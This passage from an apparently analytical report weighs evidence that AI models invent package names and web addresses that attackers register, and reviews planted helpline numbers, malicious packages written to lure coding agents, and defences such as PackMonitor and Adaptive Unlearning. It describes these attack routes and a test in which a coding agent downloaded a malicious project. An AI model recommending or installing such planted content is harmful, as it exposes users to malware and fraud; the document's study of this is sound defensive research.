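Lanyado ran the first large test between December 2023 and March 2024. Models repeatedly gave programmers the command "pip install huggingface-cli". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool called huggingface-cli, but programmers get it by installing a package called huggingface_hub. PyPI had no package under the shorter name, so Lanyado registered it and uploaded an empty, harmless package. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name, to estimate how many downloads come from scanners, the programs that automatically fetch new packages to inspect them. After three months he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli.

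*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads. It adds that the downloads may have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. This doubt is serious because anyone who knows the tool's name could easily guess the wrong command. Lanyado's nonsense package accounts for downloads by scanners, but it can't show how many people guessed huggingface-cli without a chatbot, because nobody would guess a nonsense name.

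Lanyado also found the wrong command in the instructions for a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba, where people could copy it. Hugging Face had used the name in one of its own projects and removed it after Lanyado told the company. If Hugging Face's programmers could make this mistake, many other people probably did too. The test shows that a package under such a name can attract thousands of downloads, but it doesn't show how many of them a model caused.

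The second test has better evidence of a model's role. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces the package name react-codeshift to a single change in a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The change, made on 17 October 2025, added 47 AI-written "skills", which are text files with instructions for an agent on how to do a certain kind of task. At least two of these skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift using npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. No such package existed. The name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real packages for updating old code.

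Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder. By then 237 projects on GitHub contained the command, and Eriksen traced them all to the same source. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in the same place, one user had copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major projects among them.

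The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. According to Eriksen, a new package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and from sites that keep copies of the registry, and then none. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill. This is plausible, but there were only 12, and a download by a person who read the file and typed the command would look the same in npm's statistics.

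Once the name was in the skill, an agent that followed the file could repeat the falsehood without inventing it. Even a model that had never invented a package name could therefore have run the command.

### Invented names that strangers registered

Lanyado and Eriksen registered the invented names themselves. Churilov checked whether other people register such names. Between 30 April and 7 November 2026, someone registered 25 of the 2,282 names in the study, or 1.1 percent.

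One of the 25 was an npm package that contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. Some may contain more malware, and others may come from researchers who wanted to keep a name away from attackers or from programmers who liked the name. The study has no comparison group of similar names that no model invented, so it cannot show how many of the 25 registrations happened by chance.

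The malicious npm package comes closest to meeting the standard of proof. A model invented the name in April 2026, and someone later registered it with malware. But the study tracked only names, so nobody knows whether a model led anyone to install the package. The attacker may also have chosen the name without consulting a model.

The low number of registrations suggests that attackers were not collecting invented names on a large scale. Doing so would have been cheap, since registration is free and Churilov's queries to the five models cost about $1,160. An attacker who did the same work would presumably have started with the 104 names that all five models invented, but only one of those had a new owner by November, and that package contained no code. Some names were blocked, but that explains only part of the low number, since PyPI's security team had told Churilov that 41 names on an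 earlier version of the list were available.

The list was also accidentally public for most of that time. Churilov sent it privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026, but a day later included it in the study's public files, where it stayed until 7 November. Someone else's copy of the files, made in July, still contains it.

Churilov used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names makes people register them. The comparison group was names that exactly four of the five models had invented, which had never been public. After matching the two groups by name length and how often the models produced the names, Churilov found that people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference was −2.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

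The study found no sign that publication increased registrations, but it could easily have missed an effect. If 1 percent of names are normally registered within six months, the interval still allows for an increase of 2.5 points, which would more than triple the rate. The test had a good chance of detecting a change only if publication had raised the rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. The list may also have had few readers, since one archived copy had only 20 downloads. The result is therefore not a good reason to publish such lists.

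Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models suggested in 2026 after the registries had removed malware published under them. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with harmless placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, which had deleted them. These cases show that removing a malicious package does not stop models from recommending it, but they do not meet the first condition, because the packages had existed and the models may have seen their names in training data. Anyone who had followed the same suggestions while the malware was online would have installed it, but there is no evidence that these or earlier models made them then.

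### The npm campaign of August 2026

In early August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The security group OpenSourceMalware called this slopsquatting in the title of its report, and the campaign could be taken as proof that slopsquatting was happening on a large scale.

When a programmer's software loaded one of the packages, the package downloaded another program for Windows, Mac or Linux and started it in the background. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, that program could give the attacker remote control of the computer and steal information from it. OpenSourceMalware was tracking 788 packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846, which the attacker had spread over many npm accounts with random-looking names.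 Each account published only a few packages, so npm could not stop the campaign by closing one account.

The only evidence for a link to AI is a sentence in OpenSourceMalware's report that describes the names as apparently "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated". Researchers could check whether a model had invented the names by asking models for packages of the same kind and seeing whether the names came up, but neither company reports doing this. Sonatype does not mention AI. It thinks the attacker automated part of the work by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl", a common abbreviation of "buy now, pay later", with other words.

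Dependency confusion, an older kind of attack, may explain the names better. In this attack, someone learns or guesses the name of a package that a company uses only internally and publishes a package with the same name on a public registry. The company's software may then fetch the public version by mistake. OpenSourceMalware believes the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which published more than 250 npm packages in the spring of 2026 and which The Hacker News (2026) describes as dependency confusion. Both campaigns focused on Russian banks and mobile payments, and the August malware contained web addresses of two Russian financial firms. Names full of payment jargon would suit a dependency confusion attack on such companies, which would work without any chatbot.

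The campaign therefore meets only the second condition. The label "slopsquatting" seems to have been a guess based on how the names looked. Neither report gives download counts or identifies a victim, so the number of packages is weak evidence of how much harm they did. The attacker's motive is also uncertain, since OpenSourceMalware (2026) called Moika a "gray-area" campaign in its podcast episode notes.

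### The claim of tens of thousands of downloads

The claim that malicious slopsquatted packages have been downloaded tens of thousands of times appears to rest on two figures. One is Lanyado's count of 30,000 downloads, which was for an empty package. The other is the more than 86,000 downloads of PhantomRaven, a set of 126 npm packages that Koi Security (2025) reported in October.

A PhantomRaven package looked harmless because its own code only displayed "Hello, world!", but during installation npm fetched a second package from a server outside the registry. The second package collected email addresses and information about the computer and the systems a company uses to build its software, then sent them to the attacker.

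Koi Security says the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations. One package was called unused-imports, after the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi Security argues that an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name, but its report does not show a model doing so. It also says that victims installed the packages because AI recommended them. Its evidence is that other people's packages listed PhantomRaven packages among the code they needed, which shows that programmers used the names but not where they found them.

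Programmers could have come up with some of these names without a model. ESLint, the code-checking tool that the real package extends, lets users leave out "eslint-plugin-" in their settings, so "unused-imports" appears in many correct files. Anyone who copies that name into an install command gets the wrong package. A model trained on those files could make the same mistake, so either explanation is possible. Other names on Koi Security's list include those of companies such as Airbnb and GitLab, which looks more like dependency confusion.

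The word "slopsquatting" is also now used more loosely. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, describe 88 further packages that the same author published between November 2025 and February 2026. They call the naming strategy slopsquatting, but explain it as taking unclaimed names that real projects "would plausibly use". A package can fit that description even if no model has ever suggested its name. In one group of packages, they think the author was counting on programmers to make the ordinary mistake of leaving out the first part of a longer name.

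PhantomRaven may not have been an attack. In March 2026 its author contacted Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs and denied any malicious intent. The author wanted to show companies that they were vulnerable, and possibly to claim the rewards that some pay for reports of security flaws. Koi Security had described the theft of passwords and access tokens, but Misal and Raj write that no secrets seem to have left anyone's computer, and they softened the wording of their article.

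They still had good reasons to classify the packages as malware. The code collected far more than it needed to show that someone had installed it, and the author could change it at any time without publishing a new version. The author didn't tell users they were part of an experiment and kept switching account names. People whose data the packages took without permission have reason to object, whatever the author intended.

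The 86,000 downloads average about 680 per package, well above Eriksen's 60 to 100 scanner downloads, although scanners may download a package again each time its author publishes a new version. The total does not show how many people installed the packages, let alone how many did so because of a chatbot.

Aikido's overview, *What is Slopsquatting?*, is less certain than its subtitle, which calls slopsquatting an attack "Already Happening". Asked whether it is happening now, Durnas answers "We think so", but concedes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intend with the names. The package unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests that these may come from AI recommendations, but also from outdated documentation or other packages that install it automatically.

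So neither figure comes from a documented case of malware published under a name that a model invented, though citing them together gives that impression. One is for a package whose name models did invent but which carried no malware, and the other is for packages that many researchers consider malware but whose names nobody has traced to a model.

### Agents that install malicious code

In the PromptMink campaign, the North Korean hacking group Famous Chollima published malicious packages on npm and PyPI with descriptions written to appeal to coding agents. According to a summary of an article by CSO Online, Claude Opus co-authored a change that added one of these packages to a real software project. The project's history therefore records the model's involvement, and that kind of record is missing for PhantomRaven and the August campaign.

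But Claude chose a package that the attackers had already published and advertised, rather than inventing a name. PromptMink is therefore a case of a model relying on a bad source. It also suggests that criminals may not need slopsquatting, because that requires them to predict which names a model will make up, whereas a persuasive description can work under any name.

Researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit showed in July 2026 that agents can also run code planted under names the agents invent. Their study, called HalluSquatting, covered tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* gives peak hallucination rates of 85 percent when users asked for a copy of a public code project and 100 percent when they asked for a skill. The headline of Callahan's *Researchers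 Weaponize AI Hallucinations Into Supply Chain Attack* wrongly presents the 85 percent as a rate for package names. The researchers notified the affected vendors before publication and withheld details that attackers could reuse. SecurityWeek quotes no response from the vendors.

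## Invented web addresses and wrong phone numbers in fraud, 2025 and 2026

If a model invents a web address, someone else can often register it, just as they can with an invented package name. A customer who asks a chatbot for a bank's login page could then land on a criminal's copy of that page. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting", by analogy with slopsquatting.

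Chatbots can also lead people to scammers without hallucinating. A chatbot may repeat an address or phone number that a scammer planted online, or the chatbot itself may be a fake. Public warnings tend to mix these cases with hallucination. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), for example, describes criminals who write pages for models to find, then cites a test in which a model got addresses wrong without the influence of such pages. The distinction matters because the best-documented losses of money come from planted information rather than invented addresses.

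### Netcraft's test of login addresses

In 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites, which are fake pages built to steal passwords or card details, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in fields such as finance, retail and technology. It worded the questions as a user who had lost a bookmark might. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. In the hostname login.example.com, the domain is example.com, and whoever owns the domain controls every hostname under it.

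Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated but legitimate businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, parked or without active content. A scammer could have registered some of these 28 but not all, because a parked domain already has an owner who isn't using it. None of the 97 led to a live scam at the time.

Netcraft's 34 percent is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, so it does not support the company's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site the brand does not own. Suppose a model answers 100 users' questions about one bank, giving the right domain 98 times and two different wrong domains the other two times. Two of the three domains it gave are wrong, but only two of the 100 users were misled.

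Chatbots gave wrong web addresses more often for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands. That fits the statistical explanation of hallucination, since smaller institutions' addresses appear less often in training data.

### Unit 42's search for phantom domains

A phantom domain is a web domain that a model invents and someone else could register. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026, describes a much larger search for them. An AI agent researched 913 brands and wrote questions about their websites and services. Unit 42 put 685,339 queries to two small, cheap models, released in April and June 2025, and collected 2.1 million different addresses.

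| Result of the check | Addresses | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, with no site behind it | 809,455 | 37% |
| Dead because nobody had registered the domain | about 87,630 | about 4% |
| High risk, such as parked domains and adult sites | 41,313 | 1.9% |
| Malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |

As in Netcraft's test, these are shares of distinct addresses. Unit 42 also discarded every reply that contained no address or stated that the address was unknown, and it wrote its questions to elicit invented addresses, for instance by including false premises, which models tend to accept. Some questions were about an administrator's dashboard, which an ordinary customer would never need. The percentages therefore can't show how often a user would get a dead or dangerous link.

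Random sampling alone does not explain the invented addresses. Even at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little to chance, 35 percent of the addresses were dead, compared with 33 percent at 0.7 and 43 percent at 1.5. The choice of model made more difference, with 45 percent of the April model's addresses dead and 28 percent of the June model's. But a fifth of the June model's dead addresses had an unregistered domain, a much higher proportion than for the April model, so the June model probably gave criminals more names to register.

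The 13,229 malicious addresses were already active when Unit 42 checked them. About two-thirds led to malware and 16 percent to phishing pages. They are evidence, as Unit 42 says, that models recommend dangerous sites, but it does not say how many were on domains that criminals had registered because a model might invent them. Some could be hacked pages on genuine sites.

Unit 42's most alarming figure, about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim, conflicts with its other numbers, and Unit 42 doesn't explain the discrepancy. Half of the dead addresses combined an existing domain with a made-up page. Another 40 percent put a made-up name in front of an existing domain, such as billing.example.com for a company that has no such site. Outsiders can't register either kind because someone already owns the domain. Only the remaining 87,630 or so addresses had unregistered domains,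 and they can't contain 250,000 different ones. The real number of domains may be well below 87,630, since several addresses often share one.

### Domains that criminals registered afterwards

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and checked new registrations against it. On 8 March 2026 the two models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. The domain came up at all three temperatures. On 31 March a criminal registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace to steal card details, bank transfers and identity documents. The site ran on software called Montana Empire, which also let its operator collect the one-time passwords that banks send to customers.

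In the other postal case, more time passed before a criminal registered the domain. The models produced it on 18 February 2026, and the criminal registered it 51 days later, on 10 April. The site copied the look of a national postal service and offered a malicious Android app, with a fake rating of 4.8 stars and a claim of more than two million users.

Unit 42 lists four more matches. Two were domains that imitated betting companies. One person registered them within 18 minutes of each other, 40 and 45 days after the models had produced them, and used both to target people in Bangladesh. Someone re-registered a domain resembling a European bank's after 35 days. In the fourth case, a criminal had already been using a domain that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates for 11 months before the models produced it.

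In the two postal cases, a model produced the domain name before a criminal registered it for fraud, which meets two of the three conditions for proving slopsquatting. But nobody has shown that the criminals got the names from a model, or that a chatbot sent anyone to the sites.

A simpler explanation is that criminals could have thought of these names without a chatbot. The domain in the Android case joined the postal service's name to the word "app", and others in the list added "login" or "business" to a brand. A criminal who wants a convincing address would try such combinations anyway. Unit 42 calls some of the names "structurally inevitable" hallucinations, but a person could also guess a name that predictable. The UAE domain supports this explanation, because its owner had picked the name long before Unit 42's models generated it.

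The criminal registered the UAE domain on 1 April 2025, before the newer model came out in June. This undermines another of Unit 42's arguments, which is that both models came out before criminals registered the malicious domains it identified, so the models can't have learned the names from training data.

The best evidence about a criminal's method comes from the Montana Empire case, in which Unit 42 recovered the phishing software's files, including session logs from an AI coding assistant. The logs show that the criminal used the assistant to copy the real shop's pages, write the server's code and build a way to receive stolen data through the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 concludes that it and the criminal arrived at the domain "via the same mechanism", a model's prediction. But it cites nothing in the logs about choosing a domain, and it would presumably have mentioned such a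 request had it found one.

Like Churilov's count of registered package names, the Unit 42 report has no comparison group. Unit 42 could have made one by attaching common words to the same brand names without using a model. It also didn't report how many domains on its watchlist were registered, so six matches out of a claimed 250,000 names are hard to interpret. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test from the published report because Unit 42 hid parts of the domains and didn't name the models.

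Unit 42 also does not report how visitors reached any of the sites. Criminals who impersonate postal services often send links by text message or email, and a plausible domain is just as useful for that. Unit 42 considers agents the most serious risk because they can act before anyone checks the address, but none of its six cases involves an agent.

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against malicious domains, and Unit 42 advertises it in the same report. This doesn't cast doubt on the registration dates, but phrases such as "currently active in the wild" should be read with caution. Others have repeated such claims without testing them. CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, a commentary by the computer scientist Nabil Benamar, relies on Unit 42 for the claim that attackers already use the method. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated incident-database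 entry that does not represent the OECD's official views, goes further and classifies the harm as "materialized, not just potential". The criminals' phishing software was real, but there is no evidence that hallucination brought them any victims.

### Fake pages that chatbots find by searching

Scammers have had more demonstrable success with pages that chatbots find online. In 2025, Netcraft's researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. The top link was a phishing page built with Google's free website tool. The address existed, but Perplexity failed to detect that the page was fake.

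In June 2026 Netcraft tested this more systematically by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* covers 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 1.7 percent of the answers, or roughly 49, contained a malicious link, and 0.28 percent of the links were malicious. Perplexity returned more malicious links than the other three. Copilot put a fake Wells Fargo login page first in one answer, and an AI search recommended a fake shop to a user who wanted the official site of the department store Kohl's.

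All the malicious links led to live sites that attackers controlled, not to invented addresses. Netcraft's figures of 34 percent in 2025 and 1.7 percent in 2026 are not directly comparable. The 2025 test counted domains from models that did not search the web and included harmless dead ones, while the 2026 test counted answers from search tools and included only malicious links. The change in the kind of error is more informative than the difference between the figures. A chatbot that searches has less need to invent an address, but it has to judge unfamiliar pages quickly.

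Netcraft expects attackers to focus on writing pages that AI search tools will pick up, a practice called generative engine optimization, instead of guessing which addresses a model will invent. That seems likely, since a planted page, like PromptMink's packages, doesn't depend on guessing a name, and the attacker can check whether chatbots recommend it. Planting a page can also be very easy. In February 2026 a technology journalist got several AI search tools to call him the best hot-dog eater in his profession by making the claim on one page of his own website. But Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 percent of conventional search spam, although techniques designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

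### False customer-service numbers

Scammers planted fake phone numbers online before AI search existed. They publish a number as the helpline of a well-known company and wait for customers to call. Ovide (2024) described the problem in ordinary Google results. AI answers make it worse because they can present the number as a plain fact, while a list of search results shows which site each number comes from.

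Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise in Europe. Jacobs explains in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that Google's AI Overview gave Rivlin a false number for Royal Caribbean. He called it and gave an impostor his credit card details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* puts the fraudulent charges at $768 and says that ChatGPT reportedly cited the fraudulent hotline too. According to Notebookcheck, Rivlin got the card company to block the charges and lost no money. Notebookcheck also mentions a Reddit user who got a scammer's number for Southwest Airlines from an AI Overview.

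In another case, a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after calling a false number for Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. The Free Press Journal's *Warning* (2025) attributes the number to Google's AI, but Tech Edition (2025) says only that the man searched on Google, so the number may have come from an ordinary search result. Swiggy has no customer helpline. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search, correctly described Swiggy's app as the main place for complaints but also listed several phone numbers. One was for businesses joining Swiggy, and two others were not in any official directory.

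In a more recent case, Marcia Hannon was trying to change Swiss International Air Lines flights for a group of six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their tickets was disconnected and the website's chat queue did not move, so she called a number that Google displayed. The man who answered offered to change the tickets and emailed her an authorisation form with the Swiss logo. After she signed it, American Express blocked a $4,500 charge from a merchant with no connection to the airline. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) uses the case to illustrate a problem with Google's AI answers, but does not say whether Hannon's number came from one. Couch-Friedman, who helps travellers with complaints, writes that she regularly hears from people who lost thousands of dollars after calling a number Google recommended.

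These reports leave little doubt that AI answers have sent people to fraudulent call centres. They are much weaker evidence of how much money people have lost that way, because the victims in the detailed cases either got the charge blocked or may have used an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

The largest sum, an alleged $1.3 million, is from a different kind of fraud. The FBI says that an Oregon man planted false information that appeared in Google's AI Overviews and made women believe he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took the money from dozens of women (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). The total does not show how much the AI Overviews contributed to the deception.

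Scammers now plant false helpline numbers on a large scale. They break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies, which search engines tend to trust, and add documents containing the numbers. Gizmodo describes a report by the security company Aurascape on planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google. In September 2026 three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported active campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines, travel sites and banks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) adds that thousands of new posts appear each day and that archived copies can keep supplying the false numbers after a site removes them. Some of the scammers' call centres provide the service the customer wants but charge far more than the company would.

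Google responded to the Royal Caribbean case in August 2025 by saying it had "taken action" on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements for rarer searches, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited appeared to be gone, and that its answers could take time to reflect this. More than a year later, Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for the programme that pays people who report security flaws. That rule only determines which reports earn a reward, and Google may still act on such numbers, but it gives researchers less reason to look for them.

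OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to dismiss the report. If a chatbot gives a scammer's number in one answer out of 20, an engineer who tries the question twice will probably see nothing wrong, but about 50 of every 1,000 customers who ask will get it.

### Malicious projects on GitHub

Chatbots have also recommended planted software. The FakeGit operation comprised about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub, according to *AgentBaiting* (2026), a July report by Island, which sells a secure web browser for businesses. More than 800 of the projects posed as skills for agents or as connectors between models and other software. Many copied the names and descriptions of real projects. Their instructions led users to download malware that steals passwords and takes over logged-in accounts.

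Island asked three AI tools for free software of the kind the attackers were imitating, without giving them a link. Gemini listed a malicious project first, and ChatGPT recommended the same project as the best place to start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, preferred a legitimate project but also offered a malicious one and repeated its installation instructions, including the advice to click past a security warning. In other runs, Claude Code recognised the danger and refused to recommend the project. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ на службе хакеров*, a Russian news report, that in one run Claude Code downloaded a malicious project to the test computer and stopped just before running it.

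Antipov rightly cautions that these tests don't measure how reliably the tools detect malware. Island reports a few striking examples but no failure rate. Its count of more than 14 million downloads includes repeated and automatic requests. Island also doesn't identify any victim whose chatbot recommended one of the projects.

An earlier campaign offers stronger evidence of such a victim. Netcraft found in 2025 that an attacker was diverting payments through a fake programming service for the cryptocurrency network Solana. The attacker had promoted it with tutorials, forum posts and dozens of GitHub projects. At least five programmers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. There are signs that some of them used AI coding tools, but not that the tools suggested the malicious code.

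### An impostor on ChatGPT's own site

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* that in autumn 2026 attackers used OpenAI's custom chatbot tool to publish a bot called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. The bot answered every message with a false notice about technical problems and a link that led to malware. The security company Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with the linked site but could trace only two infections to the bot. OpenAI reportedly removed one such bot on 25 September, and two days later Huntress found another.

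## Defences against planted packages and web addresses

An invented package name does no damage until someone installs malicious code published under that name. The company that runs the model, the package registry and the user each have a chance to prevent that.

### Keeping invented names out of answers

A model writes a package name token by token, so software can block an invented name before it is complete. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors a chatbot's code for the command "pip install". Once the command appears, the program checks every possible next token against a list of 706,618 packages on PyPI, and sets the token's probability to zero if no name on the list could continue with it. If the list held only "numpy" and "numba", a model that had written "num" could only go on to write one of those two names.

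Liu and colleagues tested the program on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without it, 3.3 to 8.4 percent of the packages the models recommended did not exist. With it, every recommended package existed, which follows from the design. Each answer took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer. Scores on a test of writing Python functions stayed the same, as expected, because the program acts only after "pip install".

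When the program stops a model from inventing a package name, the model has to write a real name instead, and that package may be wrong for the task. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether it was suitable. They also tested only install commands in chat answers, not project files that list packages or agents carrying out tasks. The program has to run inside the software that picks the tokens, so customers of a commercial chatbot can't add it themselves.

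Retraining changes the model itself, so it also helps where no such program is running. Joseph Spracklen, who led the study of 576,000 code samples, has since developed a retraining method called Adaptive Unlearning with three colleagues (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Ghostbusters*). The model answers prompts that tend to make it invent packages, and software looks up every package name on PyPI. Training then makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping all other tokens close to their original probabilities. Without this constraint, an early version made the model much worse at coding. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats.

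The table compares these methods with three simpler ones. The starting rates differ because the tests used different prompts and models.

| Method | Model | Invented packages before | After | Effect on speed or coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 0% | 13% slower |
| Adding real package names to the prompt | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 5.8% | 25% slower |
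| Having the model check its own answer | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 7.6% | 94% slower |
| Training on examples without inventions | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | Score fell from 72.6% to 45.7% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | Score rose from 67.0% to 68.6% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | Score fell from 77.4% to 73.2% |

Adaptive Unlearning looks much better than ordinary retraining, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained each model on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many inventions, and tested it on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The models had therefore learned more than the exact wording, but they might not do as well on other programming tasks.

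### When an attacker already owns the name

All the methods that consult PyPI treat any registered name as safe. If an attacker registers an invented name, PackMonitor will therefore allow it as soon as someone updates the list.

The effect on Adaptive Unlearning is worse, because the software would label the attacker's package as real and training would then teach the model to recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would alert the developer to this problem, which Spracklen and colleagues call "oracle poisoning". They advise training only with a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such packages. The risk is small, since strangers registered only about 1 percent of the invented names in Churilov's study.

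Checking whether a web address exists has the same weakness. A chatbot that did this would at first have rejected the two postal domains in Unit 42's report, but would have accepted them weeks later, once criminals had registered them. A list of official addresses would be safer, but no public registry like PyPI records which domain belongs to which bank or shop.

### Checking a package before installing it

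A tool can check a package's record on the registry as well as its name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested this on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. Of these, 244 used a package that did not exist, all in response to prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. None of the models invented a package in response to 189 ordinary prompts.

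Their detector first looks up each name on PyPI. This step found 215 of the 244 programs and wrongly flagged 10 others. A plain lookup got a perfect score, but only because the researchers had used the same lookup to decide which packages were invented. They acknowledge that a lookup is "structurally blind" to a name an attacker has registered.

A second step therefore examines packages that do exist. It flags those less than about six months old that have only one release, no named author or almost no description. In the test, this added ten flags, all for two young packages named in the prompts. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious, and by the test's own definition all ten flags were false alarms. The detector gave each a 30 percent chance of being a problem, a figure the researchers based on judgement, not data. That is high enough to prompt a human review,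 but a tool that blocks packages only above 50 percent would let both through. The second step can at least flag a registered name, but this test does not show that it catches attackers.

Raj and Sahu combined a lookup with a classifier that judges existing packages. If this detector flags a package, the model tries again, and after two failures a larger model takes over. They wrote 300 prompts, about a third of them meant to make the model invent packages. The detector raised no flag on the first answer for 62 percent of the prompts, and retries brought the total to 76 percent. These figures do not show how many bad packages the detector missed. The larger model produced an unflagged answer for only 14 of the 85 prompts it received. Both models belong to Meta's Llama family and often invented the same names.

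Half of the 179 packages the system flagged were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or poor imitations of well-known projects, but they have not checked them all, and many of the flags may be mistakes. Two names, pil and faiss, account for 46 of the 90 flags on existing packages. The detector reads import lines, so it could flag correct programs that use Pillow or faiss-cpu, because these contain "import PIL" or "import faiss".

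The classifier is also easy to fool in principle. It relies mostly on whether PyPI lists a maintainer and a link to GitHub, and an attacker can add such a link in minutes. Legitimate new packages often lack these details, and Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to wrongly flag them for months after publication.

### What registries block

A registry can protect everyone at once by refusing a name. A discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal about reserving groups of package names, lists four main reasons PyPI does this. The name may clash with a module built into Python, look too much like an existing project, be on the administrators' list of prohibited names, or already belong to someone who has not published anything under it. One prohibited name is requirements.txt, which people try to install when they mistype a common command.

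These rules already stop many invented names. In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI a list of at least 109 invented Python names, and PyPI's security team found that outsiders could still register 41 of them. PyPI could easily prohibit those 41, but prohibiting every invented name would be impractical, since Spracklen's first study alone found more than 205,000 and honest developers may want some of them. The rule against similar names is not enough either, because most of the invented Python names in that study were not misspellings of real ones.

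Some people have tried to protect names by registering them first. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a forum discussion, a developer describes doing this with names that begin with "mcp-", a common prefix for tools that connect models to other software. Another user, who had once tried something similar, replied that mass registration breaks PyPI's terms and that the developer should ask the administrators to prohibit the names.

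Such registrations are also hard to tell from an attack. In the summer of 2025, more than 250 accounts with inbox.ru email addresses uploaded over 1,500 empty projects to PyPI. Cyber Security News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads* described this as an attack. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the administrators first heard of the uploads from a user to whom Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a nonexistent project. They banned new accounts from the domain. They later learned that the email provider's own security team had uploaded the projects to keep attackers from using the names against its systems. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) adds that the provider apologised and stopped the practice, and PyPI lifted the ban.

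### How quickly registries remove malware

PyPI has become faster at handling malware reports. In 2023 it handled most of them within about eight hours, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). In 2025 it handled 66 percent of more than 2,000 reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025).

These times start when someone reports a package, not when the attacker uploads it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the full timeline for litellm, a popular package into which attackers had inserted malware. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the infected versions about an hour later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Malware under an invented name would reach far fewer people in that time, but it might also go unnoticed for longer. PyPI says it gets about 700 to 800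 new projects a day. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, it has one full-time safety engineer, who works with volunteers and outside reporters.

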